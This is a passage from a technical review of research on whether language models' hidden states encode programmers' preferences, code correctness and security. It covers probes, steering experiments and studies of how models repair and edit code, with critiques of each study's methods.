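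Galatolo and Beloucif also measured the distance between the average chosen reply and the average rejected reply, which was 2.63 to 3.75 standard deviations. Along a single dimension, a separation of 2.63 standard deviations would let a classifier label about 90% of replies correctly. The probes do far worse than that on two of the three datasets, so the measure is misleading. It probably adds up small differences across hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and many of those differences could be due to chance.

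Instruction-tuned models then judged the same kinds of pairs. On HH-RLHF, these judges scored between 47% and 51%, while the probes scored 57% to 62%. The comparison favours the probes, which had learned from 500 labelled pairs. The judges had only a general rubric, so they may have lacked information on what these annotators valued. The gap therefore may not show that models encode preferences they cannot recognise when asked. An automatic search for better prompts hardly helped the two judges it was tested on.

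On Nectar, some judges did better than the probes. As a judge, Gemma 3 4B chose correctly 85.0% of the time, compared with 77.7% to 79.4% for probes on models of the same family and size. For the smallest Qwen model, a classifier trained by adjusting some of the model's weights reached 85.5% with the same 500 labels, compared with 75.3% for the probe. Low accuracy from a linear probe is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the information.

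Length may account for part of the probes' success. On HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, the probes' errors were concentrated in pairs of responses with similar lengths. Galatolo and Beloucif suggest that these pairs are the most subjective, but a probe that relied on length would also fail on them. Comparing the probes with a rule based only on length would help distinguish the two explanations.

### When training weakens a preference

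The preferences a model was trained on may differ from those of the people whose choices researchers want to predict. Galatolo and Beloucif examined this with the PRISM dataset, grouping its annotators by location and age. The average hidden states for chosen and rejected replies were clearly separated in a pretrained Llama model, but much closer together in the preference-trained version. They conclude that training on mainstream preferences can erase a model's representation of other groups' preferences.

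If the same happened with code, training a model on the majority's taste could make a particular team's taste harder to read from the model's hidden states. But the evidence is a shift in average positions, and the two averages can move closer together while a probe remains just as accurate. Comparing probe accuracy for each group before and after training would be a better test.

Galatolo and Beloucif propose label propagation as the practical use. They train a probe on 500 labelled pairs, use it to label up to 50,000 more, and then train the model on those labels. In principle, the shop's reviewer could label 500 pairs of functions and have the probe label the rest.

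With direct preference optimisation on HH-RLHF, using the probe's labels beat training on the 500 labelled pairs alone for four of five models, according to an LLM judge. This advantage disappeared once the comparison model was trained on somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 real labels. A probe that is right about 60% of the time can therefore save some labelling, but its mistakes soon make it less useful than a smaller set of real labels. Other training methods were less affected by these mistakes.

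### Probes across alignment algorithms

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the training method changes how easily a probe can read preference. They trained three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on UltraFeedback with six algorithms. Two, PPO and SimPO, left probe accuracy within 0.3 points of its starting value. The table shows the other four. Among these, KTO learns from replies individually labelled good or bad, GRPO compares several replies to the same prompt, and ORPO adds a preference term to ordinary fine-tuning.

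| Model | Before | DPO | ORPO | GRPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 76.6% | 76.7% | 76.9% | 81.8% | 92.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84.4% | 80.3% | 78.6% | 94.6% | 95.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 89.0% | 84.7% | 85.4% | 94.8% | 97.0% |

Developers had already trained the "before" models to follow instructions, so these results don't show what pretraining alone provides. The labels also come from AI feedback, so the table shows at most how well the models' hidden states predict an AI system's judgements after different kinds of training.

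The high accuracy needs an explanation, because Galatolo and Beloucif's probes scored only 60% to 62% on Llama 3.2 3B with UltraFeedback, over 20 points below the "before" score here. Sinha and colleagues used 10,000 pairs where Galatolo and Beloucif used about 500, and the two teams may have prepared the data differently. But Sinha and colleagues also used reversed copies of each difference vector, and they don't state whether they kept each vector and its reversed copy on the same side of each split. If they didn't, the leak from Kirin's first version would be present here too, though it would inflate the accuracy less with 10,000 pairs because a linear probe can't memorise them all.

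The paper is also inconsistent about which token it used. The main text describes the final token of each reply, but the appendix refers to the final token of the prompt. The main text is more likely to be right, because the model hasn't processed either reply at the end of the prompt, so the two hidden states would be identical and the probe couldn't tell the replies apart.

Another possible explanation for the gains for KTO and GRPO is that the models learned the labels of particular replies during alignment training, which used the same family of datasets as the probe's pairs. Testing the probes on pairs that the models had never seen would show whether they did.

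The gains in probe accuracy didn't carry over to the models' answers. KTO raised probe accuracy on Llama by 11 points, but the model's average score on MT-Bench, a test of chat quality graded by another model, barely changed, going from 6.33 to 6.31. ORPO lowered probe accuracy by only 6 points, but the MT-Bench score fell to 2.12. A probe can therefore still separate good replies from bad ones written by other people, even when the model can no longer write good replies itself.

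In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) asked whether preference training teaches a model the preferences behind the feedback or something else that earns similar rewards. They define learned feedback patterns as training-induced changes in a model's activations that improve its performance on the training objective. These patterns would not match the feedback if, for example, annotators rated the word "precious" as positive but the trained model's activations implied it was negative.

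Marks and colleagues can measure such a mismatch because they start from a known reward. In one task, they reward a model for positive film reviews, using a list of words that people had rated from −4 to +4. They then build sets of three sentences that differ in one word, such as "great", "okay" and "awful". To estimate the feedback the model has learned to expect for the positive or negative word, they measure the distance between the activations for that word and for the neutral one, then add a plus or minus sign to match the word. They train a probe to predict this estimate and compare its predictions with the true ratings.

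A similar experiment with code could reward a model for writing fewer comments, then check whether its activations correlate with the number of comments or the length of the function. Votes alone don't allow such a precise test, because nobody knows the exact rule behind them.

### Controls for a preference probe

Kirin's corrections provide three controls: scoring each pair in both orders, keeping the pair on one side of the split, and making sure the model's input includes the text where the candidates differ. Several other controls would help establish what a probe has learned.

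| Control | How it works for code | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Swap "chosen" and "rejected" in a random half of the pairs and train again | A leak, if held-out accuracy stays above 50% |
| Surface baselines | Predict the choice from length, comments and individual words | A probe that does no better than simple cues |
| Control task | Give each function name an arbitrary label and train a probe to predict it | A probe flexible enough to memorise |
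| Split by task | Keep all solutions to one task on the same side | Reliance on features of particular tasks |
| New dataset | Train on completions and test on edits | A rule that works only for one source |

Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks for probing in 2019. The labels in a control task are arbitrary, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which label goes with which name. If the probe does this almost as well as it predicts preference, its accuracy on preference is weak evidence about what the model represents.

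A shuffled-label test must treat a difference vector and its reversed copy as one pair. Such a test would have exposed the leak in Kirin's first version, because a probe with enough weights would have scored well even on random labels. Galatolo and Beloucif shuffled the labels in their plots of the hidden states and saw the two groups merge, but this doesn't test whether a probe's accuracy is inflated. None of the three preference studies reports accuracy for a probe trained on shuffled labels or for one tested on a different preference dataset.

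Testing a probe on different data is important because the probe can rely on features that happen to work in its training data. Kantamneni and colleagues trained a probe on eight sparse autoencoder features to detect the phrase "living room" in English, then tested it in other languages. One of the eight features responded to materials for scientific experiments. The probe did slightly better in the other languages when it used only the most relevant feature.

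Across the 113 tasks, adding probes trained on sparse autoencoder features to a set of ordinary probes gave no consistent improvement. People can read descriptions of these features, which is a possible reason to use them for studying code preferences, but simple baselines could also match many of the insights the features seemed to offer.

### From conversations to code

None of these studies trains a probe on people's choices between pieces of code. *Toward Preference-Aligned Large Language Models via Residual-Based Model Steering* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2025) does use hidden states from chosen and rejected code, but it uses them to steer the model, and the pairs are meant to distinguish correct code from incorrect code.

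The methods and their pitfalls apply to code without much change. Pretrained models have been found to carry some information about people's choices, so they plausibly do so for code too. But the figure of about 60% doesn't carry over. HH-RLHF labels record which reply people judged more helpful or less harmful. A probe for code could do better, because features such as comments are easy to detect, or worse, because a reviewer's choice may depend on parts of the codebase that the model hasn't seen.

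Probes and reward models share a deeper problem, which is that their training labels reveal which features people like. A probe could learn from a few dozen of the reviewer's decisions to score shorter functions higher, even if the model has never associated short functions with what reviewers want.

An experiment to test whether a probe can read human preference from hidden states would need pairs of functions that pass the same tests, run at similar speed and trigger no security warnings. Otherwise, the probe could succeed by detecting bugs or vulnerabilities. Several programmers would say which function in each pair they would rather maintain, and some would see the same pair twice. The researchers would keep the pairs the programmers disagreed on and report them separately.

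They would then train probes on the pretrained and preference-trained versions of the same model, and test them on new tasks from new projects. If accuracy is around 60%, measuring it to within 2 points takes about 2,300 held-out pairs. The baselines should include length, comments, the number of checks and the probability the model assigns to each function, since a probe might detect only which code is more common. Asking the same models to choose between the functions would show whether their answers reflect the preferences that the probe detects.

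The most informative pairs would appear in two contexts, once for the shop and once for the payment system imagined earlier, whose maintainers insist on checking every input. Because the functions and the probe's weights stay the same, a probe that reads only length will pick the same function both times.

If the probe's choice changes to match each team's decision, the change must come from the hidden states. The researchers would also have to vary how they describe the teams, because a model could be responding to a phrase such as "checking every input" without representing anyone's preference. A stronger test would replace the descriptions with examples of code changes each team had accepted and rejected, so that the model would have to infer the team's preference.

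## Correctness, security and style in hidden states, and whether the model uses them

Researchers have also probed hidden states for correctness and security, which almost every reviewer wants from code. The labels come from tests and records of known vulnerabilities, so researchers don't have to choose whose preferences to use.

### A direction for correctness

Suppose someone submits a third version of the order function, this time with a bug:

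```python
def order_total(items):
    total = 0
    for item in items:
        total += item.price
        return total
```

The `return` is inside the loop, so the function stops after the first price. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, looked for a direction in a model's hidden states that separates working code from code like this. Their method has five steps:

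1. The model reads the task with a correct solution, then separately with an incorrect one. The prompt doesn't reveal which is which.
2. At each layer, the researchers take the hidden state at the last token of each prompt and subtract one from the other.
3. They repeat this for 15 tasks from one benchmark or 46 from another. They subtract the average from all the differences, then use principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which the remainder varies most.
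4. They use the labels to decide which end of the direction means "correct", and a second set of tasks to choose the layer.
5. To score new code, they put it in a prompt about "the amount of correctness" and take the dot product of the hidden state and the direction.

In the main test, four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had to pick the one correct solution from four candidates, so random guessing would score about 25%. HumanEval has short, self-contained problems, while BigCodeBench has harder tasks that use libraries. The table shows the range across the models.

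| How the model's choice is read | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the code, averaged over tokens | 4.8–6.4% | 21.3–36.8% |
| Stated confidence, on seven levels | 24.5–38.0% | 7.0–40.6% |
| Probability of "True" when asked if it is correct | 23.7–41.1% | 6.7–26.5% |
| Correctness direction | 50.3–56.3% | 41.4–60.7% |

The correctness direction clearly outperforms likelihood, but likelihood's 5% score on BigCodeBench is suspicious because it is far worse than guessing. The correct option was always the benchmark's reference solution, and other language models had written all the wrong ones. Models probably assign higher likelihood to code written by other models, so likelihood may mostly reflect who wrote the code. The correctness direction could also be detecting authorship, but favoring the reference solution. If it detected only whether code came from the benchmark's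 creators, it would get every question right.

A second experiment removes this clue by having each model rank ten solutions that it wrote itself. On BigCodeBench, the direction fitted to that benchmark did slightly worse than random selection for all four models. Based on counts calculated from the published percentages, it ranked a working solution first on 51 of 1,468 attempts, compared with 68 for random selection. The difference is small because the tasks were very hard, and three stronger models had failed all of them. On HumanEval, the direction fitted to that benchmark did better than random selection for two models, tied for one and did worse for one.

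A direction fitted to a few simple tasks written by a language model did better. It beat random selection for three of the four models on each benchmark, although few of the comparisons in this experiment were statistically significant. These hidden states probably do contain some information about correctness, but much less than the first test suggests.

### What happens when the recipe changes

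Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, tested 576 combinations of model, benchmark, prompt, token position, training data and method of finding the correctness direction in the hidden states. Only the method had the same best option on both benchmarks, with the average difference between correct and incorrect code working better than PCA.

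PCA can miss correctness. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, one for correctness and one for formatting, and that subtracting incorrect from correct code gives (2, 3) for one pair and (2, −3) for another. The average difference is (2, 0), which points along correctness. But PCA first subtracts this average from both, leaving (0, 3) and (0, −3), so its first component points along formatting. In real data, the correctness part varies from pair to pair, so PCA keeps some of it. The average difference can also mislead, because it includes anything that consistently separates correct from incorrect code, such as who wrote it.

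The best option for the other choices depended on the benchmark. With the average difference and a neutral prompt, averaging the hidden states over the whole solution gave 71% to 77% on BigCodeBench, compared with 48% to 54% at the last token. On HumanEval, the last token was better, at 65% to 75% compared with 50% to 64% for averaging.

The training data mattered even more on BigCodeBench. Directions fitted to the benchmark's own tasks averaged 52%. The average fell to 35% when the researchers fitted the directions to another benchmark, and to 22%, no better than guessing, when they used the tasks written by a language model.

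The researchers then tried to isolate the bug. They made small edits to correct solutions, such as changing `a + b` to `a - b`, and kept the edited versions that failed the tests, so the two programs in each pair differed only in the fault, as with the misplaced `return`. On BigCodeBench, a direction fitted to these pairs separated 83.3% of new pairs of the same kind. But when used to choose among the original four candidates, it scored 19.6%, compared with 56.7% for directions fitted to the original kind of pair. On HumanEval the gap was much smaller, 47.6% compared with 52.8%.

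Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that telling a program from a damaged copy of itself differs from judging independent attempts. Authorship could also explain part of the drop, because a damaged copy of a reference solution still looks like a reference solution. However, the score stayed at 19.0% when the researchers added versions of the faulty programs rewritten by a language model. This counts against the authorship explanation, because the rewriting should have restored some of the authorship clue, although a rewritten reference solution may still look quite different from code that a model wrote from scratch.

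The same problem could affect a direction for code style. A direction fitted to pairs of functions that differ only in their comments might separate those pairs almost perfectly but fail to predict which of two independently written functions a reviewer will accept.

### Correctness before any code exists

Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, trained a probe to predict whether code written by Qwen3-4B would pass its tests. The probe used the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written any code. The model's first attempt passed on 40.1% of the 444 competitive programming tasks.

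The results use the AUC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen task the model solves higher than a randomly chosen task it fails. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Input to the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Hidden state | 0.881 |
| Hidden state with the linear effect of prompt length removed | 0.842 |
| Prompt length alone | 0.657 |

Di Cicco averaged these figures over 50 random splits and chose the layer using only training tasks. Nonlinear models of prompt length scored at most 0.657, so length explains only a small part of the result.

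Task difficulty could explain much more of the probe's performance. Suppose the tasks fall into three equal groups, and the model solves 80% of the easy tasks, 35% of the medium ones and 5% of the hard ones. A classifier that knew only a task's group would have an AUC of about 0.85. The real groups may not be this well separated, but the probe should still be compared with a classifier that uses only difficulty. Di Cicco also limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, so the probe may partly predict which tasks need more code than that.

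This signal can't show which solution in a preference pair is better. The two order functions answer the same prompt, so the hidden state at the end of that prompt is the same for both. That state may still show that the model is likely to fail the task.

### A probe for vulnerable code

Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, trained probes on pairs of Python functions before and after a security fix. The training pairs covered four kinds of weakness, including SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts database commands into a program's input. The test used 147 real vulnerabilities of other kinds, each fixed by changing a single function. A probe succeeds on a pair if it scores the vulnerable function as riskier than the fixed one.

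For comparison, Wiryadi asked the same models whether each function was vulnerable, and compared the probability of "yes" for the two versions. The prompts gave no examples, gave a few worked examples, or asked the model to reason first.

| Method | Devstral Small | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | DeepSeek-Coder 33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 66.9% | 66.2% | 63.4% | 61.2% | 60.8% |
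| Prompt, reasoning first | 53.1% | 55.5% | 56.2% | 57.8% | 44.7% |
| Prompt, worked examples | 45.6% | 56.5% | 49.3% | 44.5% | 35.4% |
| Prompt, no examples | 48.6% | 49.0% | 50.3% | 43.8% | 33.6% |

The probes beat chance for every model, although the training data contained no vulnerabilities of these kinds. They also beat each model's best prompt by 3 to 16 points. With 147 pairs, only the largest of these leads, for DeepSeek-Coder, was statistically significant.

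The models' written answers were much less useful than their probabilities, because a model wrote the same word for both versions in 72% to 97% of pairs. A team that used such a model as a security reviewer and read only its written answers would miss information that the model had computed.

These models may still be able to recognise the vulnerabilities when asked. DeepSeek-Coder scored 33.6% without examples, which is so far below chance that reversing its answers would have made up to 66% of them correct, more than its probe got right. The probe learns from labels which direction means "vulnerable", but a prompted model has no chance to correct a reversed answer.

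The prompts also asked about one function at a time. On CodePrefBench's security pairs, where the model sees both candidates, Llama 3 8B usually chose the secure code without extra training. Those pairs may be easier, since a static analyser could label them. Still, showing the model both versions together would be a fairer test of recognition.

It also isn't clear what the probe detects. Security fixes often add a check, so labeling the longer function as safer might work well on these pairs. A probe that relied on added checks might score the guarded order function as safer than the compact one, although neither is vulnerable.

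### From correctness to preference

These results make it tempting to argue as follows:

1. A model's hidden states carry information about whether code is correct and secure.
2. Programmers prefer correct and secure code.
3. So the hidden states carry information that predicts programmers' choices.
4. So the model encodes what programmers prefer.

The evidence moderately supports the first premise. The second is true in general, but programmers can only act on flaws they notice. The developers who compared code for CodePrefBench, for example, usually saw no difference in security where a tool had found one.

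The third claim follows from these premises for pairs where one candidate has a flaw and the programmer notices it. It doesn't follow for the compact and guarded functions. Both are correct and secure, so even a perfect measure of correctness and security would give them the same score and couldn't predict which one the reviewer prefers.

A mixed dataset can hide this failure. Suppose that correctness or security decides a share s of the choices, and taste decides the rest. A probe that reads correctness and security perfectly, but knows nothing about taste, has an accuracy of:

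s + (1 − s)/2

If s is 40%, the probe's accuracy is 70%. That would look respectable for preference classification, even though the probe would be at chance on every pair where the programmers' taste mattered.

The step to the fourth claim has a different problem, which is that a hidden state can encode that a `return` is in the wrong place without encoding that people would object to it. The probe's designer knows that people dislike bugs, and that knowledge is enough to use a bug detector to predict preferences.

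A defender of the argument could reply that models may have a single direction for good code, covering both correctness and pleasant style. Researchers could test this by fitting a direction to working and broken programs, then using it to predict people's choices between programs that both work. Accuracy clearly above 50%, after controlling for length and authorship, would support the reply. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues suggest refitting their method to readability or a team's style guide, but they test only correctness. Refitting would show that the model's hidden states distinguish readable code from less readable code, which is a weaker result than finding that the correctness direction already predicts people's preferences.

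### Information that the model can't yet use

Even if a probe for taste succeeded, it would not show whether the model uses the information. In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between readable and usable information for a simpler property, the single-digit output of a short Python program.

Researchers ran two tests on the same hidden state at each layer. In one, they used a linear probe to predict the answer from the hidden state. In the other, they copied the hidden state into a new prompt that contained the question but not the program, then ran the model's remaining layers. If the model then favoured the right digit, its later layers could use the information in the hidden state.

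In Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, the probe could read the answer an average of 10.7 layers (about 38% of the model's depth) before the model could use it, counting only cases where both happened. For some programs, the model could never use the answer. When the researchers increased the depth of function calls from one to three, the probe could still read the answer at a similar layer, but the share of programs where the answer became usable and survived to the output fell from 61.1% to 2.5%.

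Intervening on the hidden states showed that some of this unused information could have helped. In one group of failures, a probe could read the answer, but the model never made it usable. The researchers took the hidden state from the layer where the probe first succeeded and inserted it near the end of the model. This corrected 22% to 38% of these failures, depending on the type of program. In another group, the model reached a usable answer, but later layers spoiled it. Reinserting the earlier state corrected 47.8% of these failures on average.

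The second test is also limited, since a model might fail to use a hidden state only because the new prompt is unusual. But the corrections show that a model can compute relevant information and still answer as if it hadn't.

### Steering towards a language or library

The most direct test of whether a direction affects behaviour is steering, which means adding a vector to the hidden states and seeing what changes. Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026) did this in *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control* for five pairs of options, including Python and C++, PyTorch and TensorFlow, and the numerical libraries NumPy and CuPy.

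To build a vector for NumPy, they averaged the hidden states over prompts for NumPy code, did the same for CuPy, and subtracted:

v = average(NumPy prompts) − average(CuPy prompts)

They then gave the model a prompt that mentioned neither library and changed the hidden state h at every token of one layer:

new h = h + αv

The number α controls the strength. The researchers used half the prompts to choose the layer and the other half to measure the effect.

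Without steering, all three models usually chose Python and NumPy, and rarely C++ or CuPy. Steering shifted these choices substantially, and in CodeGemma 7B it often determined them almost completely. The effect was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B. Models were generally easier to steer towards common options than rare ones.

Steering often worked even when the prompt explicitly asked for the other option, but if α was too large, the models produced repetitive or unfinished code. Another language model labelled each output by the library it used, so the results don't show whether the steered code worked.

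These results show that the models represent the choice of library in a form that later layers use. They provide less evidence about why a model prefers NumPy when the prompt doesn't mention a library. The researchers built the vector from prompts that asked for a particular option, so adding it may act like inserting a request into the prompt. To link the vector to the model's default preference, they could check whether the hidden state's position along the vector under a neutral prompt predicts which library the model then uses.

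The same method could probably produce a vector for sparse comments. Adding it might give the shop's reviewer the code she likes, and subtracting it would give the reviewer with the opposite preference what he likes. Because the person steering the model chooses the commenting style, success would show that the model's commenting can be adjusted, but not that the model represents what either reviewer wants.

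### Describing an option and valuing it

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a test for preference. It distinguishes descriptive representations, which capture what something is like, from evaluative ones, which capture how favourable it is to the model in its current context. In the paper's example, a model could represent an ice cream as cold (descriptive) or as good (evaluative).

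One study measured the preferences of two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, by repeatedly offering each model two tasks and recording which one it chose to do. The study calculated a score for each task from these choices, then trained a linear probe to predict the scores from the hidden state at the end of each task's prompt. The study calls the probe's weights the preference vector.

An evaluative representation should meet three conditions:

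- It predicts the model's preferences for new tasks.
- Its value for a task changes when the model's preference changes, even if the task stays the same.
- Changing it changes what the model chooses.

On new tasks, the correlation between predicted and measured scores was 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. It fell to 0.83 and 0.87 when the tasks were on topics absent from the probe's training data. But if a model preferred certain kinds of task, a probe could predict its scores well from the task descriptions alone. The researchers therefore trained a second probe on embeddings of the tasks from a separate model, a text encoder, and the probes on Gemma and Qwen both predicted the scores better.

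The next test used personas, which are characters the model is prompted to play. Gemma normally prefers harmless tasks, but its preferences change when it plays an evil character. The researchers gave the model completed answers to 500 pairs of harmful and harmless requests and subtracted the average score for the harmless answers from the average for the harmful ones.

| Probe | Normal assistant | Evil persona |
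|---|---|---|
| Preference vector in Gemma | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

The preference vector switched to favouring the harmful answers, but the text encoder's probe did not. The answers stayed the same, so a fixed description of them can't explain the switch.

The gap shrank but didn't reverse in Qwen, or in Gemma at the end of the user's request. The text encoder's probe also reversed its ranking of true over false statements when the prompt told the model to lie, so the probe isn't purely descriptive.

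In a finer test, the researchers changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography so that the character either loved or disliked a subject. Out of 50 tasks, the one on that subject changed most in score in 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen.

To test causation, the researchers added the vector to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of the other. Gemma's probability of choosing the first task ranged from about 1% to about 99%, depending on the vector's strength and sign. A random vector of the same size had no effect. The vector also steered Gemma's choices under every persona they tried, even though they had trained the probe without any persona.

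Steering produced no comparable effect in Qwen, although the probe predicted Qwen's preferences better than Gemma's. Steering may suit Qwen poorly, because Qwen sends each token through only some of its components. But without a causal effect, the evidence shows only that the information can be read from Qwen's hidden states.

### Why these are the model's own tendencies

Neither steering study uses human choices. Rahman and colleagues change which library a model uses, and Gilg and colleagues train their probe on the tasks a model picks. Some of these tasks involve coding, but the model chooses whether to do a task, not which of two solutions to accept. A model could have a strong, steerable preference for guarded functions without representing the preferences of a reviewer who dislikes them.

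The persona results suggest a way to study other people's preferences. The preference vector might represent only what the character in the prompt would like. In that case it would be wrong to call it the model's own preference, but it would be close to what researchers studying code want to find. If Gemma can infer a character's tastes from one sentence of biography, it may also be able to infer a reviewer's tastes from a sentence about her codebase.

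A parallel experiment could build on the one proposed earlier, which trains a probe on people's choices between working, secure functions and describes the reviewer in the prompt. The researchers would train a second probe on a text encoder's representations as a baseline. They would then steer the model by adding the first probe's vector at the tokens of one function and subtracting it at the tokens of the other. They would present the functions in both orders and repeat the test with a random vector for comparison.

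The important part would be to ask several questions about the same pair. Suppose the researchers steer towards the guarded function. The vector might stand for the code being short, for the model wanting to choose it, or for the reviewer accepting it. These possibilities predict different changes in the answers:

| Question to the model | If the vector means "short" | If it means "I would choose this" | If it means "this reviewer would accept it" |
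|---|---|---|---|
| Which function is shorter? | Shifts to guarded | No change | No change |
| Which would you choose? | Depends on the model's taste | Shifts to guarded | No change |
| Which will the shop's reviewer accept? | Shifts to guarded | No change | Shifts to guarded |
| Which will the payment system's maintainers accept? | Shifts to compact | No change | Shifts to guarded |

The last row distinguishes a description of the code from a judgement about whether the reviewer would accept it. The maintainers of the payment system want every input checked, so making the guarded function seem shorter should make it less attractive to them. A vector that represents acceptance should make the function more likely to be accepted by both reviewers.

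Real results would probably be messier, because a model may predict other people's choices partly from its own, and the last two columns would then overlap. The researchers would also have to keep the steering weak enough for the model to answer simple questions about the code correctly. If the model can no longer tell which function has comments, its answers about who would want them aren't useful evidence.

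## Testing preferences through the code that models write and change

A model could pick the compact order function in every comparison, and a probe could predict the reviewer's verdicts from the model's hidden states, but this would not help the reviewer if the model kept writing the guarded version. Writing code is also harder than choosing between two snippets, because the model has to produce the good version itself. Models often contradict their stated preferences when they choose between snippets, so there is little reason to assume that the code they write will match those preferences either.

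The hard part of testing action is deciding what to compare the model's code with. Researchers rarely know what a particular reviewer would have accepted, so they use substitutes, such as the smallest fix for a bug or the change that a project's maintainers made. The better a substitute matches what reviewers would accept, the more the results show about human preference. The studies below all measure action without examining hidden states, so they provide no direct evidence about encoding.

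### Fixing a bug without rewriting the function

Unnecessary changes in a repair give its reviewer more lines to check. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) took 400 short, working Python functions and broke each with one or two small changes, for example to a comparison or the bounds of a slice. The known fix is to undo those changes. Half of the fixes change a single token, and none changes more than two lines.

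The researchers measured the distance between two programs by counting the tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other, then dividing by the length of the longer program. A repair's excess is the distance it adds beyond the known fix:

excess = distance(broken code, model's repair) − distance(broken code, known fix)

Suppose the broken function has 40 tokens and the fix replaces one of them. The distance to the fix is 1/40 = 0.025. If a model's repair has 60 tokens and differs from the broken code by 30 token changes, its distance is 30/60 = 0.5 and its excess is 0.5 − 0.025 = 0.475.

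In one task that needed only a one-line fix, GPT-5.4 deleted 5 lines and added 60, including code to validate and clean up the input. Both fixes pass the same five tests. Models that are good at repairing code can still change more of it than necessary. GPT-5.5 in its High setting repaired 82.3% of the functions, but its average excess was 0.299, more than four times that of Claude Opus 4.7.

To check whether people care about this measure, three developers with five to ten years of experience compared 100 pairs of working repairs without knowing which model had written them. For each pair, they judged which repair was easier to review and which was more faithful to the original code. When a majority preferred one repair, they chose the one with less excess 94.8% of the time for ease of review and 96.9% for faithfulness.

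This level of agreement with developers is much higher than any LLM judge reached in Mittal and colleagues' study, but it concerns a narrower question. A maintainer might accept the repair that is harder to review because it adds a check the code needed. High agreement is also easier to reach when two repairs differ greatly in size.

The large repairs often resemble the guarded order function. Among 530 working repairs with an excess of at least 0.5, 64.2% added broad checks or fallbacks, and 63.2% solved the task again instead of patching the existing code. A language model devised these categories, although other models applied them consistently.

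Models can make smaller repairs when asked. Adding "keep as much of the original code as possible" to the request reduced the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131 across 50 combinations of model and setting, and the share of working repairs rose by 2.3 percentage points. So part of the problem is habit, as with the overengineering that Anthropic's documentation describes, but about two thirds of the excess remained.

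The original request may have contributed to the problem by asking the model to "fix and complete" the function, since "complete" could invite additions. A model that knows nothing about its user might also reasonably guess that extra checks are welcome. The study therefore shows that models tend to write more than a repair needs, but it does not show that they misjudge what a particular reviewer wants.

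Zhu, Lim and Kan also trained a small Qwen3 model to make smaller repairs. In reinforcement learning, a working repair earned a reward of 0.1 minus its excess, and a failed one earned −0.2. A working repair with an excess above 0.3 therefore earned less than a failed one. The table compares this method with two others on kinds of bug absent from the training data.

| Training method | Working repairs | Excess | Change on a general coding test |
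|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the known fixes | 45.8% | −0.008 | −14.9 points |
| Direct preference optimisation | 78.7% | 0.092 | −4.6 points |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.2% | 0.050 | +0.6 points |

Training by imitation produced tiny repairs that often didn't work. Reinforcement learning did almost as well when the researchers trained only a small set of added weights as when they trained the whole model. They take this as a sign that minimal editing is more a preference than a new skill. But the reward favours small edits for everyone, so it can't teach a model to recognise when a reviewer would welcome a rewrite.

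### What developers change after accepting code

In *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026) tracked how 1,141 developers edited 5,831 completions after accepting them, which gave 53,614 pairs of code before and after an edit. The votes that researchers collect in editors don't show these later changes.

The developers abandoned 31% of the completions within 15 minutes. They mostly either left the code nearly intact or deleted it completely. Accepting a completion is therefore a noisy sign of preference, since many programmers seem to accept code to try it out.

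Most of the saved edits changed what the code does rather than expressing taste. A language model classified 56% of them as changes of this kind, 14% as improvements to the code's quality (including fixes to syntax errors), 10% as customisation, such as renaming a variable, and 9% as removals.

Liang and colleagues then tested whether models could predict the final version of a completion from the developer's first edit. Suppose the shop's reviewer accepts the guarded order function and deletes its first check. A model that inferred her preference from that edit would also remove the other check and probably the comments, while one that ignored the edit might restore the first check.

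The large models' most common mistake was to undo the developer's edit in this way. It accounted for 71% of their errors on 15 problems that the researchers wrote to make the answers easier to assess. In one problem, the developer had started to add a comment, and DeepSeek V3.2 removed it and rewrote the code below.

An answer scored 0 for undoing the developer's edit, 1 for keeping it but adding nothing, 2 for a partly correct continuation and 3 for a correct one. With scores rescaled to a maximum of 1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 0.71 and DeepSeek V3.2 averaged 0.69. A program that kept every edit and did nothing else would score about 0.33. Fifteen problems are too few to rank the models, but the best ones clearly inferred something about the developer's intent.

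The prompt's instruction to "preserve semantics", or keep what the code does the same, may have caused some of the errors, because most real edits change what the code does. A model that followed this instruction might undo an unfinished change to the code's behaviour. But the prompt also included an instruction to make "the minimal necessary edits", and the large models still changed 3.5 lines unnecessarily on average.

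Fine-tuning small models on the real edits reduced the unnecessary changes to 1.5 lines, but the best of these models scored only 0.53 on the 15 problems. About a quarter of the fine-tuned models' errors came from leaving the code unchanged after the developer's edit.

Fine-tuning also brought the small models' predictions closer to developers' final code in the real data. This is weaker evidence because the researchers had no tests for that code and could compare only its text or structure. A developer might have been just as happy with a different edit, or might have changed her plans after the first one.

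The prediction task comes closer than the repair task to measuring whether a model can infer what a particular developer wants and act on it. But it mostly concerns what she wants the code to do, so a high score would be little evidence of how well the model understands her taste in code.

### Copying the code nearby

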